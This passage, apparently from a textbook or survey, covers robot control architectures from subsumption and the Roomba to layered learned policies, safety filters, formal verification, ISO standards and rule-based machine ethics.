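Chalfant (1994), in *Planning in Subsumption Architectures*, tried to keep planning inside the subsumption network. He added a predictor to each behaviour that manages others. The sensor readings that trigger the behaviour also trigger its predictor, which estimates what the sensors will detect once the behaviour has finished. These predicted readings can trigger further predictors in the same way, while the behaviours send nothing to the motors. The resulting chain of predicted readings is the plan. Simple reflexes such as obstacle avoidance need no predictor, because the higher behaviours can rely on them to work.

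Chalfant illustrates this with a maze. The robot expects to reach an intersection, and its turning behaviour rates a right turn best and going straight second best. It plans no further until it gets there. It turns right, reaches the next corner and finds the way blocked. That route's rating falls to zero, so the robot goes back and takes the second-best route.

Like Toto's map, this design needs no central store, because each predictor contains only the facts its own behaviour needs. The robot also does little work on the details of plans it may have to discard. But errors accumulate when each prediction is based on the last. Chalfant expects the planner to reduce delays and detours but reports no trials. Three-layer designs let researchers use existing planners instead of rebuilding one from behaviours, which is a large practical advantage.

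### The Roomba

The most successful behaviour-based robot is the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner launched in 2002 by iRobot. Brooks founded the company in 1990 with Helen Greiner and Colin Angle, who had written documentation for Tooth. Joseph Jones, one of the Roomba's inventors, had earlier worked at the MIT laboratory.

Jones and his colleague Philip Mass set out the control method in a patent application that year. The robot had three main ways of covering a floor. It could drive in a widening spiral, follow a wall or other obstacle, or drive straight until it hit something, then set off in a new direction. Escape behaviours tried to free it when it got stuck. An arbiter chose among the behaviours by fixed priority.

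The first models had no map, so they relied on going over the floor several times. A simple calculation shows how well this can work. If a robot moves at random and has swept an area *n* times the size of the room, it has covered a fraction of the floor of about

1 − e^(−*n*).

If a robot moves at random and drives just far enough to cover the whole floor once without overlap, it covers about 63 per cent of it. Driving twice as far covers 86 per cent, and three times as far covers 95 per cent. A robot that drives in neat rows could cover nearly everything in the shortest of these distances, but only if it can keep track of its position. For a cheap robot in 2002, driving for three times as long was easier. Coverage in real rooms is lower than these calculated figures, because a robot moving at random rarely gets through a narrow door. Following the walls helps it find the door.

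The Roomba 980, launched in 2015, used a camera to recognise features of the room and estimate its position while building a map. It cleaned in rows, and if its battery ran low, it recharged and resumed where it had stopped. The i7 of 2018 kept its map between runs, so the owner could name the rooms and ask it to clean only the kitchen, which made it taskable in Gat's sense. The fast reactions remained necessary, because a stored map does not include a shoe somebody has just dropped, and a robot that misjudges its position near a staircase still has to stop at the edge.

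The Roomba supports both sides of the old dispute. Millions of people bought a useful robot that had no map, which shows that simple reactions can do a real job, as Brooks argued. But iRobot added maps once cameras and processors became cheap enough, and a robot has to represent rooms if customers want it to clean just one.

iRobot's business has since declined. In January 2024 Amazon abandoned its plan to buy the company. iRobot adopted laser mapping across a new range of vacuum cleaners in March 2025, years after its competitors. That December it filed for bankruptcy protection, with a plan to transfer ownership to Picea, the Chinese company that manufactured its robots.

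### Language models above learned policies

In the robots described so far, people wrote the reactions by hand, but many newer robots learn them. To build a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements, engineers take a model already trained on images and text and train it further on recordings of robot movements. Some of these models choose movements from a fixed list, as a language model chooses words, while others generate continuous values for the joints or the hand. Roboticists call a learned mapping from observations to movements a policy.

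*Towards Agentic Robots*, a survey by Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains why many designers put another layer above the policy. On a long job, the robot has to track its progress, change its plan when something moves and recover from mistakes. Vision-language-action models alone do not do this consistently. Gat and Bonasso added a sequencer and a planner for much the same reasons.

In Hi Robot, which the company Physical Intelligence introduced in February 2025, the upper layer sends the lower layer instructions in ordinary language. The upper layer is a vision-language model that processes the camera images and the person's request, such as a sandwich without tomatoes. About once a second, or whenever the person speaks, it issues a short command like "pick up one slice of bread". The lower layer, a vision-language-action model, turns the command into movements.

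Figure's Helix, from the same month, separates its layers by speed. A model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second. A network with 80 million parameters sends commands to the arms, hands and upper body 200 times a second. The large model passes the small one a list of numbers instead of words, and the small one sends roughly 25 commands using that list before the next list arrives. Nvidia's GR00T N1, from March 2025, runs its two parts at about 10 and 120 cycles a second.

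Below the learned policy there is usually a layer of analytic control, meaning formulas that engineers have written out. A common one sets the torque of each joint:

torque = *k*₁ × (target angle − actual angle) − *k*₂ × speed.

The first term pulls the joint towards its target and the second slows it down so that it doesn't overshoot. With *k*₁ = 40 and *k*₂ = 2, a joint that is 0.1 radians short of its target and moving towards it at 0.5 radians a second receives a torque of 4 − 1 = 3 newton-metres. The formula drives the joint towards its target even if a table is in the way. In Physical Intelligence's π0.5, introduced in April 2025, controllers of this type followed the model's commands with no separate check for collisions.

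Some designers have begun to replace this layer too. In January 2026 Figure added a third network to Helix to keep the robot balanced and coordinate its body 1,000 times a second. The company said the network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

### Whether the upper layer helps

Physical Intelligence found that Hi Robot followed complicated requests better than a single-layer policy trained on the same data. The single-layer policy tended to fall back on its usual routine, for example clearing everything from a table when the person had asked for only some of the items. The company also tried OpenAI's general model GPT-4o as the upper layer, but Hi Robot's own upper layer followed instructions about 40 per cent more accurately. A capable language model is therefore not enough, because the upper layer also has to issue commands that suit the robot's situation and that the lower layer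 can carry out.

The model π0.5 first writes down the next subtask and then produces the movements for it. In tests, it did better with this step than without it. However, the second-best version was trained to predict subtasks but skipped the step when running the robot. Much of the benefit therefore came from learning to divide up a job during training, and a smaller part from a separate planning step during the job.

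A general-purpose model can also control a robot without a specialised policy. Qin and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra directly commanded a simulated robot's hand with no training on the tasks. It used camera images and corrected its movements based on the results. Over 42 tasks it succeeded 22.48 per cent of the time, compared with 19.34 per cent for the best policy trained for robots and 6.91 per cent for π0.5.

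This is a striking result for a model without robot-specific training, but all the scores are low, and the test was in simulation. The survey points to the time and computing needed for each decision. A robot catching a cup as it slides off a tray can't wait for such a model to decide. This delay is the strongest remaining reason to have a fast layer underneath, and Gat gave the same reason in 1992.

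### What today's robots share with Brooks's

Today's layered robots run their control loops in parallel at different speeds, so a slow calculation doesn't delay a fast one. Helix's small network reads only the large network's latest output, so it misses any output that is replaced before it can read it. Brooks's modules lost messages in the same way, because their buffers held only one at a time.

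Gat's rule about memory still holds in some systems. In Qin and colleagues' MEM, the lower policy receives a short history of video, while the upper policy keeps written summaries of earlier events. Alfred's controller and sequencer divided their memories in a similar way. Prediction has spread further than Gat recommended and now reaches the fast layer, because some vision-language-action models learn to predict future images together with movements.

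Robot designers have largely abandoned two of Brooks's other principles. He built each behaviour by hand and could name the module responsible for it, while a learned policy contains thousands of movements in one set of parameters. He also rejected a central store of knowledge about objects, but a vision-language model is close to one, since the same network recognises the cup, interprets the request and selects the next step for every job.

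The lower layers have also lost some independence. When Allen's upper layers stopped, level 0 still moved the robot away from people. If the large model in a system like Helix stops, the small network has only an old list of numbers to work from, and the formulas below it hold the joints at their last targets. Neither of these lower layers is a complete controller in Brooks's sense unless engineers add a safe response for that case.

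Failure detection has also moved to the higher layer. A learned policy normally produces a movement whether or not the last one worked. Qin and colleagues give the example of a robot that has pulled on a drawer and needs a new image to decide whether to reach inside or pull again. If the slow model makes that decision, the robot may already be reaching for a closed drawer when the answer arrives.

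## Keeping people physically safe

A robot running a learned policy wastes a movement if it reaches for a drawer that is still closed, but it can injure someone if it reaches for a cup while their hand is in the way. The rest of the controller can prevent the injury only if it can override the policy's motor commands.

### Which layer has the last word

In subsumption, higher layers normally take priority because they can replace the messages of lower ones. The lowest layer usually handles collision avoidance, so every layer added later can override the behaviour that matters most for safety. Hartley and Pipitone had a similar problem in mind when they wrote that the lower layer should sometimes take priority.

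A reflex is secure only if it has a route to the motors that no higher layer can block. In the 1986 version of Allen's controller, the halt message had such a route because it went directly from Collide to Forward. The commands to run away did not, because Avoid could suppress them at the input to Turn. If a programming error had made Avoid ignore obstacles on the left, Runaway would still have worked out how to retreat from a person on that side, but Turn would have received Avoid's command instead.

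Even the halt was secure only as long as later designers did not interfere with its wire. RAVON, a 400-kilogram off-road vehicle at the University of Kaiserslautern, avoids this risk in its last safeguard, the bumpers. Proetzsch, Berns and colleagues explain in *Formal Verification of Safety Behaviours of the Outdoor Robot RAVON* that the bumpers connect directly to the emergency stop, so no behaviour can overrule them.

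### How far a robot travels before it stops

A protected halt also has to come early enough. If a robot moves at speed *v*, takes a time *t* to react and then brakes at a rate *a*, it needs a distance of

*v* × *t* + *v*² / 2*a*.

A robot that drives at 0.5 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 0.5² / 2 = 0.125 metres to brake to a stop. If it checks its sensors once a second, as Allen did, an obstacle may appear just after a reading, and the robot drives another 0.5 metres before it reacts. It then needs 0.625 metres in all. If it checks every 0.04 seconds, like the modules of Genghis, it needs only 0.145 metres. Checking even more often saves at most another 0.02 metres, so the designer then gains more by slowing the robot down. At half the speed, it needs about 0.04 metres.

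The gap must also allow for the person's movement. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second towards the slower-reacting robot covers 2.25 metres in the 1.5 seconds the robot takes to stop, so the gap has to be almost 2.9 metres at the start. For the faster-reacting robot, it has to be about 0.96 metres. In both cases the person can still walk into the robot after it has stopped.

These figures all assume that the sensors detect the obstacle. In the simulated runs of *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, some sonar beams glanced off the walls and did not return in time. Suppose the robot approaches a glass door at such an angle from 2 metres away. It takes four readings on the way if it checks once a second, and 100 if it checks every 0.04 seconds. The extra readings do not help, because the angle stays the same and the door deflects every pulse, so the robot hits the door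 at full speed in both cases. More frequent checks would help if each reading independently had an even chance of detecting the door. Four readings would then all miss it about 6 per cent of the time, and 100 would almost never all miss it.

Adding a different kind of sensor helps more than using a faster one. RAVON has stereo cameras and laser range-finders as well as bumpers. A bumper detects glass, but only on contact, so the robot has to stop within the distance the bumper can compress. With a bumper that compresses by 2 centimetres and a reaction time of 0.04 seconds, the robot in this example could drive no faster than about 0.16 metres per second.

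### Proving that readings stay in range

Allen ran for a few hours without a collision, but this doesn't show what it would do in situations it never encountered. A proof can cover every situation that fits its assumptions, and simple reactive controllers are well suited to proof because they have few states and store little.

Brooks suggested such a proof in *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, based on his descriptions of behaviours by their sensor readings. The designer starts with a reading in the permitted range and considers every situation that could have produced it. For each situation, the designer works out where the robot's action could lead and which readings could follow. If all of those readings are also in the permitted range, the behaviour can continue indefinitely. Because the designer deals with the sensors' uncertainty in the proof, the robot does not have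 to keep track of it.

Brooks did not carry out such a proof in the article, but an invented example shows how one works. A robot follows a wall and should keep its sonar reading between 40 and 80 centimetres. The sonar can be wrong by up to 5 centimetres. If the reading is below 55, the robot moves 10 to 15 centimetres away from the wall. If it is above 65, the robot moves the same amount towards the wall. Otherwise it goes straight and may drift by up to 5 centimetres either way.

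- A reading of 40 to 55 means a true distance of 35 to 60. After the correction, the distance is 45 to 75.
- A reading of 55 to 65 means a true distance of 50 to 70. After the drift, the distance is 45 to 75.
- A reading of 65 to 80 means a true distance of 60 to 85. After the correction, the distance is 45 to 75.

In every case the next reading is between 40 and 80, so the proof succeeds. It also shows that the correction has to be at least twice the sonar's error. If the robot corrected by only 5 centimetres, a reading of 40 could mean a true distance of 35. The robot would then move to 40, and the next reading could be 35, which is out of range. The proof does not cover a pulse that never returns, because it assumes that every reading is within 5 centimetres of the true distance.

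### A verified off-road vehicle

Model checking automates this kind of argument. A program called a model checker checks every state a controller can reach against written requirements. Proetzsch and colleagues applied model checking to the behaviours that slow and stop RAVON. The vehicle can drive at 3 metres per second, so a mistake in these behaviours could be serious.

A speed command from the upper layers passes through a series of modules on its way to the motors. When an obstacle is close or the vehicle tilts too far, a slowing behaviour becomes active, on a scale from 0 to 1. It outputs a speed of zero and reduces the influence of the upper layers' command. A module below then averages the two speeds, weighted by their activity. If the slowing behaviour's activity is 0.25 and the upper command's influence has fallen to 0.75, the result is three quarters of the speed the upper layers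 commanded. This result goes directly to the motors, so the low-level behaviours here have final control over the speed.

The team wrote eight requirements. The output speed must never exceed the input speed. If nothing is near and the vehicle is level enough, the two speeds must be equal, so that the vehicle never slows down without reason. If an obstacle is very close or the tilt is extreme, the output must be zero. In between, the vehicle must slow down gradually. The team also checked that each triggering condition could occur, because a program that could never register an extreme tilt would trivially satisfy "stop if the tilt is extreme".

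The number of states depends on how finely the controller measures speeds, distances and angles. With 3 bits, or eight levels, for each value, the controller had 1,024 reachable states and the check took 0.95 seconds. With 8 bits, or 256 levels, it had over 33 million states, but the check took only 8.85 seconds on an ordinary PC. The check is fast because the checker handles large sets of states together instead of one at a time.

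The check also ruled out letting the most active behaviour take full control instead of averaging, a change the team had considered. The model checker showed that, depending on how they programmed the change, the vehicle would either stop without slowing first or receive a higher speed than the upper layers had requested. An engineer might have needed many test drives to find the second fault.

The team then generated the robot's code from the verified program, which avoids mistakes in copying it by hand. The requirements are about the command that leaves the program, so the team goes slightly too far in concluding that the robot is guaranteed to slow down and stop as required. At 3 metres per second, with braking of 3 metres per second squared, RAVON would travel another 1.5 metres after a command of zero speed. The engineers have to choose a stopping threshold that allows for this, and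 the proof would hold even if they chose badly or the cameras failed to detect a ditch.

The proof does not cover steering or the behaviours that evade obstacles. Proetzsch and colleagues acknowledge that the complete network has too many states to verify without better methods. Their result therefore supports keeping safety-critical behaviours few and simple, and placing them directly before the motors.

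### Including motion in the proof

A proof can also cover braking if it includes the physics. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017) modelled a robot's decisions together with its equations of motion. They proved their results with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument. The proofs hold for any values of braking, acceleration and reaction time, as long as the robot stays within the chosen limits.

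Writing out the proof exposed a gap in a well-known method, the dynamic window algorithm, which allows a robot any speed up to √(2 × distance × braking rate). For an obstacle 0.125 metres away and braking of 1 metre per second squared, the limit is 0.5 metres per second. That limit is correct only if the robot brakes immediately. With a reaction time of one second, the robot would hit the obstacle before it started to brake.

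Mitsch and colleagues also had to define what counts as safe when other things move. Nobody can promise that a robot will never be in a collision, because someone may run into it while it stands in a corner. They therefore proved several weaker properties. Under passive safety, the robot is never moving when a collision happens. This still allows it to stop right in front of a forklift truck. Passive friendly safety also requires it to leave the other party enough room to stop, which is a distance of more than

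*V*² / 2*b* + *τ* × *V*,

where *V* is the other party's top speed, *b* its braking rate and *τ* its reaction time. For a forklift that travels at 3 metres per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared and has a driver who reacts within one second, this is 2.25 + 3 = 5.25 metres.

The result depends on the assumed values. If the forklift can reach 4 metres per second, it needs 8 metres, and the proof doesn't cover a robot that has left only 5.25. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) therefore adds a monitor that checks the proof's assumptions about the surroundings while the robot runs. Adam, Anisi and Ribeiro (2025) also combine a formal model of a farm robot's safety controller with checks during operation. Such a monitor helps only if the robot can still do something safe when an assumption fails, and by then it may have too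 little room.

### Letting the simple part overrule the complex one

Nobody can verify a large learned policy the way Proetzsch and colleagues verified RAVON's stopping behaviours. An alternative is to leave the policy unverified and put a small, trusted component between it and the motors. The simple part then overrules the complex one, which reverses the order in subsumption.

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, is an early version of this idea. It has two controllers and a switch. The complex controller normally runs the machine and can be as sophisticated as designers like. The simple controller performs less well, but engineers have verified that it can bring the machine to safety from a known set of conditions. The switch transfers control to the simple controller before the machine leaves those conditions.

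The switch has to act early enough to allow for what the complex controller might do before the next check. In the stopping example, the robot drives at 0.5 metres per second and the switch checks every 0.04 seconds. If the complex controller accelerated at its maximum of 1 metre per second squared until the next check, the robot would cover about 2 centimetres and reach 0.54 metres per second. It would then need nearly 15 more centimetres to stop. The switch therefore has to act when the obstacle is about 17 centimetres away, even if the complex controller is behaving perfectly at that moment.

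Mitsch and colleagues use their proofs similarly. They describe the set of decisions proven safe as a "safety net" underneath any control algorithm. A monitor checks whether each decision is in this set, so the designer can replace the algorithm without repeating the proof.

### A barrier against one approaching obstacle

Many recent safety filters correct the complex controller's commands instead of switching it off. They often use a control barrier function, a quantity *h* that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The filter requires that

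d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*,

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* changes and *α* is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from the limit, *h* may shrink quickly. Close to it, *h* may shrink only slowly, and at the limit it may not shrink at all.

Suppose a robot has to stay at least 0.2 metres from a trolley that is rolling towards it at 0.3 metres per second. Let *h* be the distance minus 0.2. If the robot drives forwards at speed *v*, *h* shrinks at *v* + 0.3 metres per second. With *α* = 1 per second, the condition becomes *v* ≤ *h* − 0.3. The policy keeps outputting a speed of 0.5 metres per second.

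| Distance to trolley | *h* | Fastest permitted speed | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 1.0 | 0.7 m/s | Drives at 0.5 m/s, as requested |
| 0.8 m | 0.6 | 0.3 m/s | Slows to 0.3 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.3 | 0 | Stops |
| 0.3 m | 0.1 | −0.2 m/s | Backs away at 0.2 m/s |

The filter picks the permitted command closest to the one the policy requested. If the robot can also move sideways, it can often pass the obstacle and keep going. In the last row, if there is a wall behind the robot, no command satisfies the condition, so the designer has to decide in advance what the robot does.

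The basic condition also assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. A filter with *α* = 10 lets a robot approach a stationary obstacle at 0.5 metres per second when it is 5 centimetres from the obstacle's limit. The mobile robot in the earlier example would need 12.5 centimetres to stop from that speed. A robot arm can usually brake harder, but for a heavy vehicle the condition has to include the braking distance.

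### Filters on learned policies

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, added such a filter to Physical Intelligence's model π0.5. At the start of each run, a vision-language model identified the object most likely to be in the way. The program used cameras to locate the object and enclosed it in a virtual ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. It enclosed the robot's gripper in a second ellipsoid, and the filter kept the two apart. Across 1,600 simulated runs with stationary obstacles, the filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 82.9 to 31.1 per cent. The robot also completed its task more often, because it knocked objects into its own way less often.

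Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle, yet almost a third of the runs ended with a collision. The proof assumes that the system has identified the right object and that the ellipsoid covers all of it. The team attributes most of the collisions to cases where these assumptions were false. Others happened because the filter did not protect the rest of the arm.

Locating the obstacle only once is another weakness. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the obstacles move for a second and a half during each run. A filter that received the obstacles' exact positions only at the start hardly reduced collisions in three of the four sets of tasks. Averaged over all four, 76 per cent of runs had a collision without a filter and 71 per cent with this one. The team's own filter, which updated the positions at every step, reduced the figure to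 27 per cent.

In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) tracked a moving object and also protected the wrist and forearm. This table shows results for π0.5 with and without each filter. Task success includes runs where the robot finished the job but hit something.

| Test | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, filter | Task success, no filter | Task success, filter |
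|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, stationary obstacles | 82.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Park and colleagues, moving obstacles | 76.3% | 26.9% | 69.4% | 69.1% |
| Agarwal, mostly moving obstacles | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9% | 61.4% |

The tests differ in their tasks and obstacles, so the rows cannot be used to rank the filters. In all of them, though, the filter prevented more than half of the collisions with little or no loss of task performance, and collisions still occurred in more than a quarter of the runs. Some of these collisions are very minor, because Agarwal counts one whenever the object moves by more than a millimetre. The filter reduced recorded contacts between robot and object from 53.9 to 13.2 per cent of runs. On a real arm, the robot touched the object in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it, and completed 11 placements with the filter and 13 without.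 This is a small sample, but the results are consistent with the simulation.

Better vision would prevent only some of the remaining collisions. In the condition where the object moved furthest, Agarwal's filter had collisions in 22.4 per cent of runs, and still had them in 18.4 per cent when the simulator gave it the object's exact shape and movements. The filter does not protect the elbow and upper arm, and its barrier condition does not include the object's speed. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) found that perception had a larger effect on the task itself. The robot consistently succeeded more often with filters that had exact information than with filters that relied on images.

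The filters also differ in what they do when no safe command exists. The one from Park and colleagues makes an emergency stop, while Agarwal's lets through the original command from the untrusted policy. Agarwal leaves a safe fallback to future work, but a robot near people should not use the filter without one.

### Braking instead of dodging

A filter that pushes the robot aside may take it into situations unlike those in its training data, where a learned policy works less well. Hu and colleagues observed arms that avoided an obstacle and then behaved erratically. *VLPSA* (2026), which describes a filter for the whole arm, reports cases in which the policy, once off its path, directed the arm to pick up an object that the filter would not let it touch.

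Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, avoid this with a filter that changes only the robot's speed, slowing or stopping the arm along its intended path. Before each short movement, the filter checks that the arm could complete it and then stop without endangering anyone, wherever they might move in the meantime. If the check fails, the arm carries out the last stopping manoeuvre that passed. Like Simplex, it always has a verified fallback.

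The team tested the braking filter on a real arm that sorted blocks while a person took other blocks from the same table. The arm finished the task in 80 per cent of 30 runs, compared with 43 per cent when it used a barrier filter that moved it aside. Across all the tasks on the real robot, the policies succeeded roughly 80 per cent of the time, both with the braking filter and with no filter. They broke the safety limits in every run without a filter and in none with the braking filter.

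These results seem to contradict those of Hu and colleagues, whose barrier filter improved task success. The difference probably comes from the obstacles. An arm that only brakes would wait a few seconds for a hand to move away, but it would wait forever for a bottle in its path. Römer and colleagues designed their method for moving obstacles and left stationary ones to future work. A household robot would need to go around obstacles when it can find a safe way and brake when it can't.

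### The standards

Römer and colleagues take their safety limits from two of the modes in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. Speed and separation monitoring requires the robot to stop completely before anyone can touch it. Power and force limiting allows contact that is too gentle to cause pain or injury.

For a robot that takes a block from someone's hand, the team set a limit of 0.265 joules if the hand can move freely and 0.014 joules if the robot could trap it. For a fork moving towards a person's mouth, the limit was 0.001 joules because the fork might hit an eye. If the moving part of an arm has an effective mass of 4 kilograms, these limits correspond to speeds of about 36, 8 and 2 centimetres per second, so a speed that is safe for one job may be unsafe for another.

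Three ISO standards divide up the robots themselves:

| Standard | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their installation | Published; revised in 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Robots outside industry, such as personal care robots | First published in 2014 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively | Committee draft by June 2026 |

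TÜV Rheinland, a testing company, assesses industrial robots against ISO 10218, and against ISO 13849 and IEC 62061, which cover the parts of a control system that perform safety functions.

The third standard is meant to cover robots that existing standards leave out, such as a humanoid carrying boxes in a warehouse. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial workplaces. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless trucks, excludes robots that balance. ISS's *ISO/WD 25785-1* (2025), a Serbian catalogue entry, lists the new standard as a working draft in June 2025, and a year later ISO had begun consulting on a committee draft. The standard will apply only where the public has no access or restricted access, so it will not cover a humanoid in somebody's home.

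### Why a humanoid cannot simply switch off

For most industrial robots, an emergency stop can cut the power, and brakes hold the joints or wheels in place. The ISO draft covers robots that lack this option, which it defines as those that "could become unstable in the absence of power".

A two-legged humanoid balances by constantly adjusting its joints, so it falls without power. If a robot 1.6 metres tall with a mass of 60 kilograms topples like a rigid rod, its head hits the ground at nearly 7 metres per second. The fall releases about 470 joules, well over a thousand times the limit that Römer and colleagues set for a free hand. The robot may also land on the person it was stopped to protect. Locking the joints does not help, because a rigid body falls just as easily.

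Keeping the power on but freezing the robot in position fails too if it is in mid-stride. Its body is still moving forwards, and it has to put a foot far enough ahead to stop itself. In a common simplified model of walking, that distance is

speed × √(height of the centre of mass / *g*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. At 1 metre per second, with the centre of mass 0.9 metres above the ground, the robot has to place its foot about 0.3 metres ahead of its centre of mass. If a person's foot or a box is in that spot, it needs another solution at once.

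A humanoid therefore has to move in order to stop safely. It may take a step, stand still, and then crouch or sit down before the power goes off. Designers can also program it to fall in a less harmful way. *Physical AI* treats protecting balance and recovering from falls as part of controlling the whole body. All these responses need working motors, sensors and software.

This undermines the division of labour in Simplex. The trusted component in a wheeled robot only has to apply the brakes, which an engineer can verify fairly easily, but in a humanoid it has to keep a complicated body upright. On Figure's robots, a learned network has done this since January 2026, so nobody knows how to fully verify the component that would have to make the robot safe. If the network fails, the main protection left is for people to be further from the robot than it is tall.

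## Building in moral conduct by rules and reflexes

A robot that never hits anyone can still behave badly, for example by handing a knife to a toddler, parking in front of a fire exit or filming someone in the bathroom. To prevent this, designers can give the robot rules or have it acquire good conduct through learning or evolution. Writers on machine ethics, the study of how to make machines act morally, call these approaches top-down and bottom-up, but roboticists already use both terms for something else.

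### Two meanings of "top-down"

In robotics, a top-down controller plans before acting, while a bottom-up controller builds behaviour from simple reactions. In machine ethics, the terms describe where the moral standard comes from. A top-down designer programs a moral theory or code into the machine, while a bottom-up designer sets up examples, rewards or competition from which the machine develops its own way of acting. *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) discusses both approaches and hybrids of the two.

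The two meanings are independent, so a controller can be top-down in one sense and bottom-up in the other:

| | People supply the moral rule | The machine learns or evolves its conduct |
|---|---|---|
| **Reacts to sensors** | A bumper wired to the emergency stop | Small robots that evolve signals to each other |
| **Plans ahead** | A planner that rejects plans that break a rule | A planner that rates plans by learned human preferences |

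Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen later developed the division in their book *Moral Machines*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they aim for "functional morality". A machine has this if it monitors and adjusts its behaviour in light of the harm it may cause or the duties it may neglect, even if it isn't conscious.

Yale Scientific traces the bottom-up approach to evolutionary and developmental psychology and to game theory, and compares it to the way children learn right from wrong through experience. The approach also resembles behaviour-based robotics, in that the designer sets up simple parts and suitable surroundings and relies on good conduct to emerge. Brooks conceded that nothing guarantees this in advance. Top-down designers have a different problem, because general principles conflict and somebody has to decide which one gives way. A hybrid of the two approaches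 resembles a three-layer robot, with quick habits below and slower reasoning above.

### Asimov's laws as layers

The best-known top-down code comes from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who set out three laws in his 1942 story *Runaround*. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey people unless this would break the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless this would break either of the others.

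Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics are ranked by priority, so they look easy to build as layers. Higher layers override lower ones in subsumption, so self-protection goes at the bottom, obedience above it, and the First Law, which protects humans, on top. The lower two are fairly simple to build. A sensor under the robot's front edge stops the wheels at a staircase, and a spoken order supplies a heading that suppresses the stop. The robot will then drive down the stairs if anyone tells it to, as Asimov's ranking requires.

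The First Law is harder to place among the layers. If it is the top layer, the designer builds it last and tests the other layers around people before it is in place. If it is the bottom layer, every later layer can suppress it, so a rule against striking people would need a protected route to the motors, like the one RAVON's bumpers have.

That rule can be a reflex, because a sensor reading is enough to trigger it and the response is always to stop. But the reflex contains no concept of injury, and it would also prevent the robot from shaking hands. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives a more serious example, in which a robot that strictly follows the First Law refuses to perform life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient.

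The rule against allowing harm cannot be a reflex. Suppose a toddler is crawling towards an open staircase and the robot is across the room. Nothing is close to the robot, so its reflexes have nothing to respond to. A designer could add a detector for children near stairs, but would then need others for hot pans, full baths and open pill bottles. In all these situations the harm has not happened yet, so the robot has to predict it. On the staircase, it has to predict that the child will fall, classify the fall as harm, and compare doing nothing with calling out, blocking the way or grabbing the child, which might also cause an injury.

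Asimov's story *Runaround* describes an arbitration problem. A robot on Mercury is ordered to fetch a vital material from a dangerous pool, and ends up circling the pool. This happens when a controller adds commands together instead of ranking them. If the order pulls with a strength of 2 and the danger pushes back with a strength of 200/*d* at *d* metres, the two cancel at 100 metres. Under a strict ranking, the robot would have obeyed the order and perhaps been destroyed. A man frees it by putting himself in danger, which brings in the First Law.

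### Weld and Etzioni's two constraints

Oren Etzioni, who had disputed Brooks's view that intelligence needs a body, and Daniel Weld tried to make part of the First Law precise enough for a planner. An ordinary planner searches only for actions that achieve its goal. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagine a construction robot that fills a pothole as ordered but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway.

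They defined two kinds of constraint:

- **dont-disturb(C)** means that no action in the plan may make C false if it was true at the start.
- **restore(C)** means that if C was true at the start, it must be true again at the end, unless the goal itself requires otherwise.

A dont-disturb constraint outranks a person's order, which outranks a restore constraint. A robot should therefore refuse an order that it can carry out only by causing forbidden damage, but it may leave a drawer open if the order requires it.

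One of their examples is a program with orders to free up disk space and a constraint against deleting files that have no backup on tape. It considers deleting a paper that exists only on the disk. The planner has four ways to deal with such a threat:

1. Disavow it, if the harmful condition already existed at the start. This fails here because the paper still exists.
2. Confront it, if the action does harm only under certain conditions, by making sure those conditions don't hold. This also fails, because deleting a file always removes it.
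3. Evade it by changing something else so that the constraint still holds. The program can copy the paper to tape first.
4. Refuse the action and look for another.

Each check takes little computation. The amount grows with the number of effects the action has multiplied by the length of the constraint. Because the constraints refer to the starting situation, they can never contradict each other, and the agent does not have to repair damage that was there before. But the constraint "do not make the child unsafe" therefore does not require a robot to help a child who is already in danger when the plan begins.

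Weld and Etzioni considered extending the constraints to other people's actions, which would cover harm through inaction, but found several difficulties. The agent has no record of what the people around it are trying to do, so it might put away tools they are still using, which they would probably find extremely annoying. It might also neglect its work to keep checking whether anyone was about to do something dangerous.

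They rejected purely reactive agents for this purpose because a designer would have to engineer the reactions separately for every goal, and again for each user with a different idea of harm. Their planner accepts a new constraint without being redesigned, but it requires complete and correct information, actions with predictable results, and a world that only the agent changes. A file system comes close to meeting these conditions at quiet times, but a kitchen with a toddler in it does not. The planner also has no general concept of harm, so a person still has to list the conditions worth protecting.

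### Robots that evolved to help or mislead each other

Dario Floreano, a roboticist in Lausanne, and the biologist Laurent Keller tested the bottom-up approach on robots with very simple controllers. The controllers evolved from random ones, as in Nolfi's experiment, and nobody programmed the robots to be honest or generous.

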